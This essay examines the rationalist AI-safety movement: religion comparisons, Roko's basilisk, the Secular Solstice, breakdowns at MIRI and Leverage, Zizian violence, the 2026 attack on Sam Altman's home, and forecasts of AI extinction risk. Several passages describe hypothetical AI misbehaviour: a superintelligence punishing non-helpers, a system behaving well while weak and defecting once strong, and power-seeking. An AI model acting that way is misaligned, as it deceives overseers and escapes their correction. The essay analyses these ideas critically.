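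A functional definition of religion is based on what a set of beliefs does for people. The sociologist J. Milton Yinger called religion a system of beliefs and practices with which a group struggles with the ultimate problems of life, such as death. By this standard a movement is religious if it gives its members meaning, ritual, a community and a story about how everything ends. Rationalism gives all four to at least some of its members, as Soviet communism did. A functional definition doesn't depend on whether the beliefs are true, so calling a movement a religion in this sense can't show that its beliefs are false.

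Scholars also speak of "implicit religion", a term the English priest Edward Bailey used for commitments that organise people's lives as a faith would, though those people don't call them religious.

At least one group has come close to worshipping AI. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, set up a church called Way of the Future to promote the worship of a godhead based on AI. In The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, calls the church a "literal" example of religious belief in technology. But the church was not a rationalist project, and Yudkowsky's attitude to superintelligence is nothing like worship, since he has asked governments to ban it.

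### The scholarly case

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the best-known academic comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the world as it was, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation that people would receive purified bodies so that they could live in it. He found the same features in popular books on robotics and AI, whose writers were frustrated by the limits of the body, looked forward to a world run by intelligent machines, and hoped to move their minds into computers. He expanded the argument into a book in 2010. In an article that year, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, he attributed these beliefs to the apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture.

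Geraci's pattern fits the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with their machines around 2045, much better than it fits Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he didn't want to be a cyborg and didn't expect the first superhuman minds to come from merging humans with machines. He had stopped using the word "singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings. He also thought it was false to tell people they were on course for wonderful times. The old apocalyptic writers comforted their readers with the certainty that God would win, but in Yudkowsky's account nobody guarantees a rescue.

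The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, warns about millennial thinking in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). The same book includes Yudkowsky's paper on AI risk, a possible example of such thinking. Hughes defines millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced by a perfect one, and he finds it far outside Christianity. Buddhist scriptures foretell that after a terrible war people will live for thousands of years in a mild climate, with wishing trees in the public squares to provide whatever they need. This weakens Geraci's claim about where the hopes came from. People in many cultures have wanted to stop dying, and engineers could have come to want it without being influenced by the Book of Revelation.

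Hughes lists four errors that millennial thinking encourages. Rationalist history contains a candidate for each.

| Error | What people get wrong | A possible rationalist example |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian | They are too optimistic | Yudkowsky in 1996, in a hurry to reach the singularity |
| Apocalyptic | They are too pessimistic | "Death with Dignity" in 2022 |
| Fatalist | They think nothing they do can change the outcome | The view that someone will build superintelligence whatever governments do |
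| Messianic | They give one person, group or project a unique role in history | The plan for a small private team to build Friendly AI |

Hughes added that a belief can look like one of these errors and still be correct. Americans who feared a nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, were right to be afraid. All four errors worried him because they lead people to underrate politics. Yudkowsky's 2001 argument that a ban on AI could never work is a fair example. As Yudkowsky became more frightened, he also became less millennial by this measure. His present campaign for a treaty is close to what Hughes recommended, which was to engage with governments and regulate whole fields instead of picking out heroes and villains.

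Hughes also warned that millennial movements divide the world into friends and enemies, and hate people with a slightly different version of the faith most of all. Ozy Brennan recognises this in rationalists' dislike of Marc Andreessen, telling Religion News Service that "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran". But Brennan also described going to parties where half the guests thought the other half were driving humanity extinct, and a strict sect would not have invited both groups.

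Journalists have made the comparison more loosely. In The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, the political scientist Henry Farrell put Kurzweil among the prophets of heaven and Yudkowsky among those who "feared the day of judgment". Cade Metz called Lighthaven, the movement's Berkeley campus, a "temple" in The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025). Epstein told Religion News Service that the belief system around AI was more influential than most of the world's religions. Tara Isabella Burton's *Rational Magic*, in The New Atlantis, described rationalists who had turned towards mysticism. One of them, a pastor's son named Vogel, lost his faith during "a vision of God being sacrificed on the altar of truth".

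Vogel's story resembles Torres's, and a movement that answers large questions may plausibly attract people who have recently lost their old answers. But many people leave a church without coming to fear AI. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a participant tells Metz that the analogy with religion isn't "an adequate explanation" of what goes on in rationalists' heads, and that he needs to understand the ideas too. For instance, the argument that investors heard explains more about why they backed DeepMind than its likeness to the Rapture does.

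### Roko's basilisk

The closest rationalism has come to a doctrine of hell was a post on LessWrong in July 2010. A user called Roko suggested that even a benevolent superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. The sooner it existed, the more lives it could save, and fear of punishment might have made those people work harder. If they had died, it could punish simulated copies of them. The threat could work only on people who had thought of it, so reading the post seemed to put the reader in danger. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills with its stare.

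The argument is seriously flawed because by the time the machine exists, people have either helped or not, and torturing them would achieve nothing. The threat has force only if the machine would carry it out anyway and people today could reliably predict that it would, which they can't do for a mind that nobody has designed. The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?* compares the argument to Pascal's wager, which says that people should believe in God because they lose little if they are wrong and escape hell if they are right. Both arguments are open to the objection that some other god might punish believers, or some other machine might punish the people who helped.

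Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for five years, and the ban made the idea famous. The anthropologist Beth Singler (2016), in *Don't read this post*, quotes a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Later writers dismissed the reports of panic as exaggerated or inconsequential, according to Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk*. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, about 9% of roughly 1,600 respondents said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk. Another 12% said they had, but only because they worried about everything. Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought Roko's argument worked, but objected to anyone publishing an idea they believed to be dangerous.

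Singler calls the basilisk an example of implicit religion. Orbiter quotes her as finding it interesting that an "explicitly secular community is adopting religious categories, narratives and tropes". She is right that the argument has a religious form, but the basilisk is weak evidence about what rationalists believe. Churches taught hell for centuries, while LessWrong's founder forbade anyone to mention this version of it and most readers were unmoved. The ban was the most religious part of the affair, because a respected teacher was suppressing a text to protect his readers from it.

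### The Secular Solstice

Rationalists also have a holiday, the Secular Solstice, which is better evidence than the basilisk because they chose it and kept it. Raymond Arnold, a web developer who had moved from Catholicism to humanism, founded it because he wanted a humanist tradition. He and 19 friends tried it out in a New York apartment one evening in December 2011, according to Hayden Royster's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday*, published by Interfaith America.

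According to Secular Solstice, the holiday's website, participants at the first Solstice lit oil lamps, LEDs, plasma balls and imitation lightsabers, and sang about the first winter campfires and the newest technologies. They slowly put out the lights until one candle remained, and told stories about a universe that is often cold and uncaring and the people who had worked to make it less so. Then they put out the candle and sat together in darkness, before lighting everything again and singing about a brighter tomorrow. Fifty people came the next year and 150 the year after. Groups now hold Solstices in several American states and in Canada, Britain, New Zealand and Russia. In New York, about a hundred people stay at a hotel for a long weekend around the ceremony, according to *Solstice Season 2025* (2025).

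The Berkeley Solstice of 6 December 2025 filled a 490-seat theatre and had a live band and a 28-person choir named after Thomas Bayes, the mathematician behind Bayesian inference. According to Royster, it opened with Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life". Speeches between songs included one about freezing a friend's body after death. The chandeliers dimmed a little with each sombre item. At the darkest point Arnold sat on the edge of the stage and whispered, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He thought this might be the last Solstice. The lights then came back up during songs such as "Not Resigned". The safety researcher Robert Miles read an adaptation, about AI, of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on living under the threat of nuclear war. It urged people to be found working, teaching, playing with children and calling their elected representatives. Yudkowsky stood up in the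 audience and said, "Going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue." The evening closed with a song in which humanity waves goodbye to the dying sun.

The Solstice clearly resembles a church service. Arnold has described himself as a "village priest", and one LessWrong user called the event the most church-shaped thing they had ever seen outside a church. Anna Tchetchetkine, a director of the choir, told Royster that it felt sacred to her in a way and compared the season to a pilgrimage. By the functional definition, the people in that theatre were practising something like a religion.

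They didn't have to share the same beliefs about AI to take part in the evening, however. Tchetchetkine said she was less pessimistic than Arnold, though she found his fears plausible. Arnold wrote afterwards that the theme had been important to do once but wouldn't be healthy every year, and audience feedback showed that a small minority had felt alienated or annoyed. Disbelief in God is closer to a requirement. When *General thoughts on Secular Solstice* criticised the holiday's overall story, someone replied that hostility to religion was "a feature of the rationalist community, not a bug", and that rejecting faith was an unofficial test for full membership.

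### Does the likeness make the warnings false?

Ruby Thelot argues in *The AI Apocalypse* that the predicted AI catastrophe is "no different than the ones of yesteryears", so the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

Sounding religious doesn't make the project a religion. Anything that might kill everyone, or let people live for centuries, will sound religious, because both have been religious subjects for thousands of years. The first atomic bomb had religious associations too, and it worked. Robert Oppenheimer named the test Trinity, apparently with John Donne's religious poetry in mind, and later said it had made him think of a line from Hindu scripture.

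Hughes gives a less violent example. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers were going to treat the year 2000 as 1900. Some Christians took this as a sign of the End Times, and some secular people bought generators and guns. Meanwhile, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and replacements. Almost nothing went wrong on the day. Many analysts thought the work had prevented serious failures, although others still dispute whether it was worth the cost. The religious excitement was no guide to whether the computers had a fault, and someone had to read the code to find out.

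A more serious argument is that prophets have announced the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. But if a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so a list of such predictions can contain only failures, however good the reasons for some of them were. Predictions of disasters that people survive are a fairer comparison, and their record is mixed. Virologists, for example, correctly warned for years that a new respiratory virus could cause a pandemic.

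Horgan once called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, and in their interview he asked Yudkowsky why that was wrong. Yudkowsky answered, "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people." He argued that whether a self-improving AI keeps finding larger improvements or runs out of them depends on facts about algorithms, and that some people will be escapist either way. He compared the sensible attitude to looking in the closet for goblins, instead of deciding there are none because only foolish people believe in them.

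People who can judge the technical arguments don't need to consider why others are worried. Most people can't judge them, so they rely partly on the fact that clever people are worried, and then the reasons for that worry matter. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. If experts are four times as likely to warn of the danger when it is real as when it isn't, their warning should raise her estimate to about 17%. But if she learns that these experts have a strong need for a story about the end of the world, and would be only 1.2 times as likely to warn of the danger when it is real, her estimate should be about 6% instead. The religious comparison can therefore cancel most of the weight of the experts' opinion, but it can't lower her estimate below the original 5%, and it doesn't affect any argument she can check herself.

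Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning against Mormon missionaries, who tell people that they will know the Book of Mormon is true by a burning feeling in the heart. People who expect such a feeling may well have it even if the book is false, so it is poor evidence. Dread felt at the Solstice, in a dark theatre in Berkeley, is also poor evidence. Somebody who left more convinced that AI would kill everyone had been moved by the music and Arnold's voice, which would have sounded the same if he were mistaken.

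Critics have long mocked belief in the singularity as "the Rapture of the Nerds". In *Imaginary Positions* (2008), Yudkowsky complained that reporters thought believers expected to be uploaded into heaven while everyone else was left behind. He had never met anyone who thought so, and suspected that reporters had decided the singularity was a religion and then filled in the missing doctrine. His own proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, was meant to serve everybody, including people who had never heard of it. But the doctrine had some basis. Hughes quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that humans who stayed too long on "slow Earth" might routinely be eaten by faster minds. In Moravec's account, though, a person's safety depended on being fast, not on believing in the singularity.

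### Motives and tests

Members of religious movements often believe what they want to be true, and often protect their predictions from failure. People can check whether rationalists do the same, even if the comparison to religion can't settle whether AI is dangerous.

Yudkowsky's first view, that a superintelligence would be kind because it was wise, is just what a person hoping for salvation would believe. He gave it up for the view that everyone he knows will probably be killed, which is hard to explain as wishful thinking. Under both views, his own subject was the most important in the world. If he has a motive for deceiving himself, it is more likely the wish to matter than the fear of death. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a claim that is easier to test, that forecasters tend to expect machines to save them from death just within their own lifetimes. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong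 and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and didn't find this pattern. Forecasters of every age tended to put it 15 to 25 years ahead, which suggests neither a fear of death nor much knowledge.

The usual comparison for failed predictions is with the followers of William Miller, an American preacher who calculated from the Bible that Christ would return by 1844. When he didn't, some of them decided that the date had been correct but that the event had taken place in heaven, which nobody could check. Yudkowsky hoped in 1999 to have a self-improving AI by 2010 at the latest. He stopped giving dates, rather than claiming afterwards that the AI had arrived unnoticed, and told Horgan that nobody could know whether the crucial threshold was near or far. This was more honest than setting a new date, but also harder to refute.

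Some of his other claims are easy to test and have held up well. He told Horgan that if human engineers couldn't push AI beyond the human level, chess programs should have stalled near the level of the best players, and they hadn't. The mathematical proofs of 2026 support him too. His central claim, that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, is harder to test. Bad behaviour from weaker systems supports it, but good behaviour doesn't count against it, because a system may behave well while it is weak and stop once it is strong enough. Many respectable fears have a similar problem. Scientists can't test how many people would survive a full nuclear war, so they study parts of the problem, such as how much smoke burning cities produce. Pessimists about AI could likewise say in advance which results from a model that isn't yet dangerous would make them less worried.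 Those who can't name any deserve some of the suspicion that Miller's followers do.

### Who gets called religious

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei asked people who share his concern about AI to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risk in "a quasi-religious way". He thought some of the least sensible voices had become the loudest in 2023 and 2024, and had put people off by sounding like religion or science fiction and by demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In a footnote, he added that prophecies of salvation are unhelpful for the same reasons.

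Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this an ad hominem attack meant to lower the standing of anyone much more worried than Amodei. He blamed the backlash against AI safety mainly on a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake. He also found it ironic that the complaint came from the head of a company named Anthropic, in an essay that opens with a scene from the science fiction film *Contact*. He said Andreessen, on the other side, had made the most religious statement he had seen recently by calling AI the Philosopher's Stone.

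Amodei offers an argument as well as the label "quasi-religious". He thinks pessimists mistake a vague theory about incentives for proof, and that real models learn a wide range of humanlike motives from their training instead of a single goal to pursue at any cost. Mowshowitz replies that the theory doesn't depend on a single goal, because power is also useful to a machine with many goals. The label doesn't resolve this disagreement. Amodei himself describes AI as a "rite of passage" and says that the outcome will depend on "our spirit and our soul", so a reader who dismissed the pessimists for their tone would have to dismiss him too.

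Yudkowsky himself had given a more useful version of the warning in December 2007. *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* begins with a report by Cade Metz, who would write about Lighthaven 18 years later, that Wikipedia's senior administrators had closed ranks against their critics. Yudkowsky thought that any group with a cause tends to admire itself too much and to resent dissent, and that neither a good cause, such as building an encyclopedia, nor a devotion to reason prevents this. Calling an idea rational, he wrote, is like putting a "Cold!" sign on a hot house, where someone still has to run the air conditioner.

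Rationalists publish their probabilities, print long attacks on their own institutions, and disagree enormously about their supposed central doctrine. But many of those in Berkeley also share houses, employers and now a holiday with people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Any of them who came to think the danger was small could lose a lot by admitting it. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* finds that Yudkowsky shows little interest in running a cult, though some people drawn to his writing have wanted to join one.

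## What has belief in the project done to the people who hold it?

Many rationalists think everyone's survival may depend on work that only a few hundred people are doing. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to join them, and weaker reasons to sleep, see old friends or follow ordinary rules. Critics say the belief has damaged people's judgement and, in a few cases, led to violence.

### A community that judges its own work

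*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines four places where people in AI safety form their views: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It concludes that several overlapping movements have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what is true, and whose recruiting and research support each other. It gives the example of a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and lets the forums influence her choice of career. She ends up building language models while reading safety papers posted on those forums, and most of the people who might correct her learned the subject the same way.

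Other sciences also train their own recruits and review their own papers, but a cancer drug eventually works or fails in patients. Nobody can yet run such a test on a claim about superintelligence, so agreement among the people who study it is weaker evidence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that these researchers avoided academia's problems by working outside universities, but may have lost some of its strengths. Their critics in AI ethics are nearly as insular. About 83% of collaborations on papers in the two fields are between researchers in the same field.

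Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023) is based on four years of watching effective altruists online without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them, including 242 from LessWrong. She also compared old versions of websites and traced who funded whom. She didn't interview members, because the movement's central organisation coaches them on talking to outsiders and she expected them to be franker on their own forums.

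Gleiberman found two movements under one name, a public one that raises money for the global poor and a core that has cared about AI and existential risk from the beginning. In 2012 William MacAskill wrote approvingly that new members tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were often convinced later by the arguments about existential risk. Gleiberman prioritized posts by leaders and core members, so her study is good evidence of what they hoped would happen. It can't show whether the recruits who changed their minds were manipulated or simply found the arguments good.

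Interviews give a less uniform picture. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer heard more dissent from the standard views than expected, which is some evidence against groupthink. But the interviewer had asked people not to defer to others' opinions, and they may defer more at work.

### Breakdowns around MIRI and Leverage

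In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published an account of a psychotic breakdown she had in 2017, during which she believed she was evil and had done terrible damage to the world. She described a workplace where people expected powerful AI soon, kept research secret from colleagues and worried that sharing the wrong idea could help end the world. She wrote that others around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality had also had breakdowns. Scott Alexander replied that drugs and a different group of friends deserved more of the blame, though he later qualified his claim about the friends.

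About 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives, so a community of several thousand would have dozens of cases whatever its members believed. Several cases around one small institute would be harder to attribute to chance, but the institute's work might have attracted people already at risk.

The best account of Leverage Research, a separate organisation in the Bay Area, comes from Ozy Brennan's article in Asterisk, which draws on interviews with ten people connected with troubled rationalist groups. Leverage's researchers wanted a complete theory of the mind. They drew diagrams of one another's beliefs and practised "belief reporting", which meant resolving to tell the truth and then saying what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them, and end the relationship.

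When the theory proved incomplete, some researchers turned to massage-like "bodywork" and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Later many of them took the occult seriously, and people had to work around each other's belief in magic even when deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries. Leverage split into factions that fought each other with rituals. Brennan's interviewees didn't blame any one person. A trainer who broke a colleague down in a six-hour session might be losing sleep to panic attacks caused by her own sessions.

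### The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists around a blogger, Ziz LaSota. Six people, two of them members, have died in violence connected with the group. According to prosecutors, tenants from the group attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, with a sword in California in November 2022, and he shot one of them dead. At the end of that year, a member's parents were shot dead in their Pennsylvania home. In January 2025, Lind, the main witness against his tenants, was killed, and prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with the murder. Three days later, a US Border Patrol agent and a member of the group died in a gunfight in Vermont.

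Teresa Youngblut, 22, could be sentenced to death over the agent's killing. *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026) reports that in July her lawyer asked a judge to protect the evidence, some of it on officers' personal phones, and complained that the prosecution had shared little after 18 months. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that LaSota will represent herself in a federal gun case in Maryland. That case is not about any of the deaths.

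Brennan thinks the Zizians acted as they did because of their beliefs, whereas scholars of abusive groups often treat beliefs as excuses and look for the cause in threats, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader. For years the Zizians had argued for an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose well, under which they should always escalate when threatened. The reasoning was that if everyone can predict that you will fight back whatever the consequences, nobody gains by threatening you, so nobody will. But this deters only people who can make that prediction. A landlord who wants his rent doesn't know his tenant's decision theory, so it can't deter him, and the tenant ends up in a fight that the theory was supposed to prevent.

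Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, which fits Brennan's view that nobody had to coerce the members. But Brennan calls this part of the essay speculative, because the group has no former members to interview.

### Which groups went wrong

Brennan also looked at rationalist groups that demanded a lot of their members and turned out reasonably well. One was Benton House, an early shared house meant to attract talented young rationalists. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed, and on tired mornings he told himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. The people around him helped him learn real skills, and he became less depressed and more settled. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health. So a troubled past or a belief in enormous stakes doesn't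 necessarily ruin a group.

| Group | How members spent their time | Result, according to Brennan |
|---|---|---|
| Benton House and groups like it | Learning practical skills, playing games about probability | Members became more independent |
| Center for Applied Rationality | Testing techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each | Some blurring of teaching, management and therapy, but nothing like Leverage |
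| Leverage, the team starting a cryptocurrency | Building a product | Fairly functional |
| Leverage, the psychology teams | Analysing one another for up to ten hours at a time | Mental health crises, belief in demons |
| Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival | Building the camp, dissecting people's hidden motives | Alleged sexual abuse by the leader, lasting distrust of other people |

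Groups did better when they had a goal outside themselves that they could visibly fail to reach. They did worse when members spent their days in tense discussions of one another's minds, where nothing could show that they were wrong. Isolation made this worse. Leverage's researchers lived together, mostly dated each other, and got their meals, therapy and post through the organisation. Its teams kept their research secret, so the healthier ones couldn't see what was happening in the others. The leader of Black Lotus, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist, used isolation deliberately. When a follower objected to something he had done, the leader consulted several others and sent whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector.

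Fear of AI is another pressure. Someone who thinks humanity is about to die out, but who can't get a job working to prevent it, may attach herself to any project that promises to let her help. If she thinks her depression is what keeps her from helping, she may accept almost any treatment for it. Rationalists also admire people who act on an argument's conclusion even when it is strange. That habit served them well early in the Covid-19 pandemic, but it is dangerous in someone who has taken the argument on trust. Taylor told Brennan that such people "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Effective altruists often defer to one another too, but Brennan thinks this usually leads to shallow opinions about charities, so deference alone doesn't lead to crime.

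Brennan advises rationalists to keep work, housing and therapy separate, to have friends outside the movement, and to distrust any long argument that concludes hurting people is fine. This advice is sensible whether or not the diagnosis is right. The diagnosis is uncertain partly because Brennan is a rationalist and the interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. Long, tense conversations may also be a symptom, since a group that is already falling apart has more to argue about.

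### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, setting a gate on fire. The fire hurt nobody. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. The authorities say he had travelled to the city to kill Altman, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Prosecutors also say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

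Moreno-Gama had written about "our impending extinction". Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reported that PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, said he had posted 34 messages on Discord. AI safety groups condemned the attack.

He faces federal charges as well as state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, to which he pleaded not guilty on 5 May, according to Newsday (2026). His public defender, who told Fox News that he has autism, called the case "a property crime, at best". At a hearing on 8 July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (Rodríguez, 2026). His diagnosis could qualify him for a programme that offers treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not yet asking for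 that. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police had been looking for a young woman who phoned his hotel two days before the attack, in case he had help.

Some Silicon Valley figures, including Marc Andreessen, accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Yudkowsky condemned the violence.

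The accusation has some force. A person who believes that a company is about to kill everyone, and that nobody will stop it lawfully, can easily conclude that he should stop it himself. But the conclusion doesn't follow even if both beliefs are true. Killing Altman would have left OpenAI's models, chips and competitors in place, and would have made a treaty harder to win by discrediting the people who want one. Only governments could impose the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky has called for since 2023.

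If the defence is right that Moreno-Gama was psychotic, illness may explain why he acted at all, and his fear of AI may explain why he allegedly chose Altman. People who give frightening warnings to millions, whether about AI, climate change or abortion, should expect a few disturbed listeners. They can reduce the danger by saying often and plainly that violence would be wrong and wouldn't work, but to remove it they would have to keep quiet, which would be a poor choice if the warning is true.

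### Are rationalists worse than other people?

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". A murder with a philosophical justification gets far more attention than an ordinary one. Nobody has compared the community with a similar group of young, educated and often lonely people who moved to an expensive city, and doing so would be hard because nobody knows how many rationalists there are.

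America has had roughly six homicides a year for every 100,000 people, so 10,000 average Americans would suffer about six in ten years. The expected number is about two if only the 3,083 people who answered LessWrong's 2016 survey count as rationalists, and well above six if every regular reader of Alexander's blog does. Educated people kill much less often than average, so the six deaths linked to the Zizians look worse than this comparison suggests. But all six trace back to one small group, so they are weak evidence of how often rationalist groups turn violent.

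However common misconduct is among rationalists, it can't settle whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. The orthogonality thesis could be correct even if the Zizians are murderers. Misconduct matters more when people have to take rationalists' word, as with a forecast based on private judgement or a promise that secret research is safe.

What belief in the project has done to believers matters most for the plan to have a small, careful team build a superintelligence and use it to stop everyone else from building one. Under that plan, the world would have to rely on the team's sanity and good character, with no way for outsiders to check its work. Leverage's teams were also small, secretive and convinced of their importance, and they couldn't keep their own members safe. A treaty that limits AI training would require much less trust in rationalists, because inspectors from rival governments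 could count the chips themselves.

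## Is the project a sound basis for public policy?

Rationalists argue that governments should sign a treaty on chips because advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone. Critics answer that nobody knows how likely that is. They also complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, that AI companies profit from the warnings, and that a small group of people shouldn't decide what humanity worries about. Any of these complaints could be fair even if superintelligence is dangerous, because a government has to justify its policies to people who don't share its fears.

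### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI can't justify restricting what people do. They know of only three ways to defend a probability to a sceptic, and they think all three fail here.

An insurer prices a young driver's policy by looking up how often similar drivers have crashed. There are no past cases of human extinction, and the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, tell us little about whether people could lose control of a superintelligence. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects that extending the trend in deaths caused by AI so far would give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate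 would describe today's AI rather than the later systems people are worried about.

Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how rare large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of governments' attempts to control it.

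That leaves personal judgement. A good record makes a forecaster's judgement worth something, but it shows very little about how well they judge rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, though the second never gives a forecast below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better. The same rule gives an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens, so a forecaster who isn't sure has a reason to guess high.

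This is a good argument against trusting an estimate of 1% over an estimate of one in a million. It is weaker against the higher figures in the debate, because a few dozen forecasts are enough to show that someone gives a 25% chance to events that happen 1% of the time. But a forecaster who passes that test on elections may still be very bad at predicting superintelligence.

A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable. This is true of predictions about AI progress, which people can check within a few years, but nobody could be rewarded for correctly forecasting extinction. Numbers do show disagreements that phrases like "a serious risk" hide. But they can also mislead, as when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist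 because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

### The tournament and the survey

The most careful attempt to produce such numbers took place between June and October 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts, many of them specialists in particular dangers, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. It paid them both to be accurate and to persuade one another. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, that the median superforecaster gave 1%, and that the two groups disagreed most about AI.

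| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Months of argument changed few minds. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the reasoning by the time they came. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and half of the experts dropped out.

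The wording of a question may matter even more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Someone who means "possible, but very unlikely" may write 1% on one form and one in a million on another. The institute's staff expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions, but hadn't tested this.

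By 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four tests of AI ability, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

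The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate over all the questions, partly because both had expected too much of clean hydrogen and carbon capture. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change, and the more accurate ones did not share a particular view of long-term risk. The results therefore don't show that the experts are right about extinction. Superforecasters who thought AI was safe because it would stay weak have lost that reason, but those who thought people could control a powerful AI still have theirs. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by the spring of 2026, the experts and superforecasters on another of its panels had raised their expectations of AI's impact in 2040.

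A much larger group has answered similar questions more quickly. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites the next round, their 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted AI safety research prioritized more.

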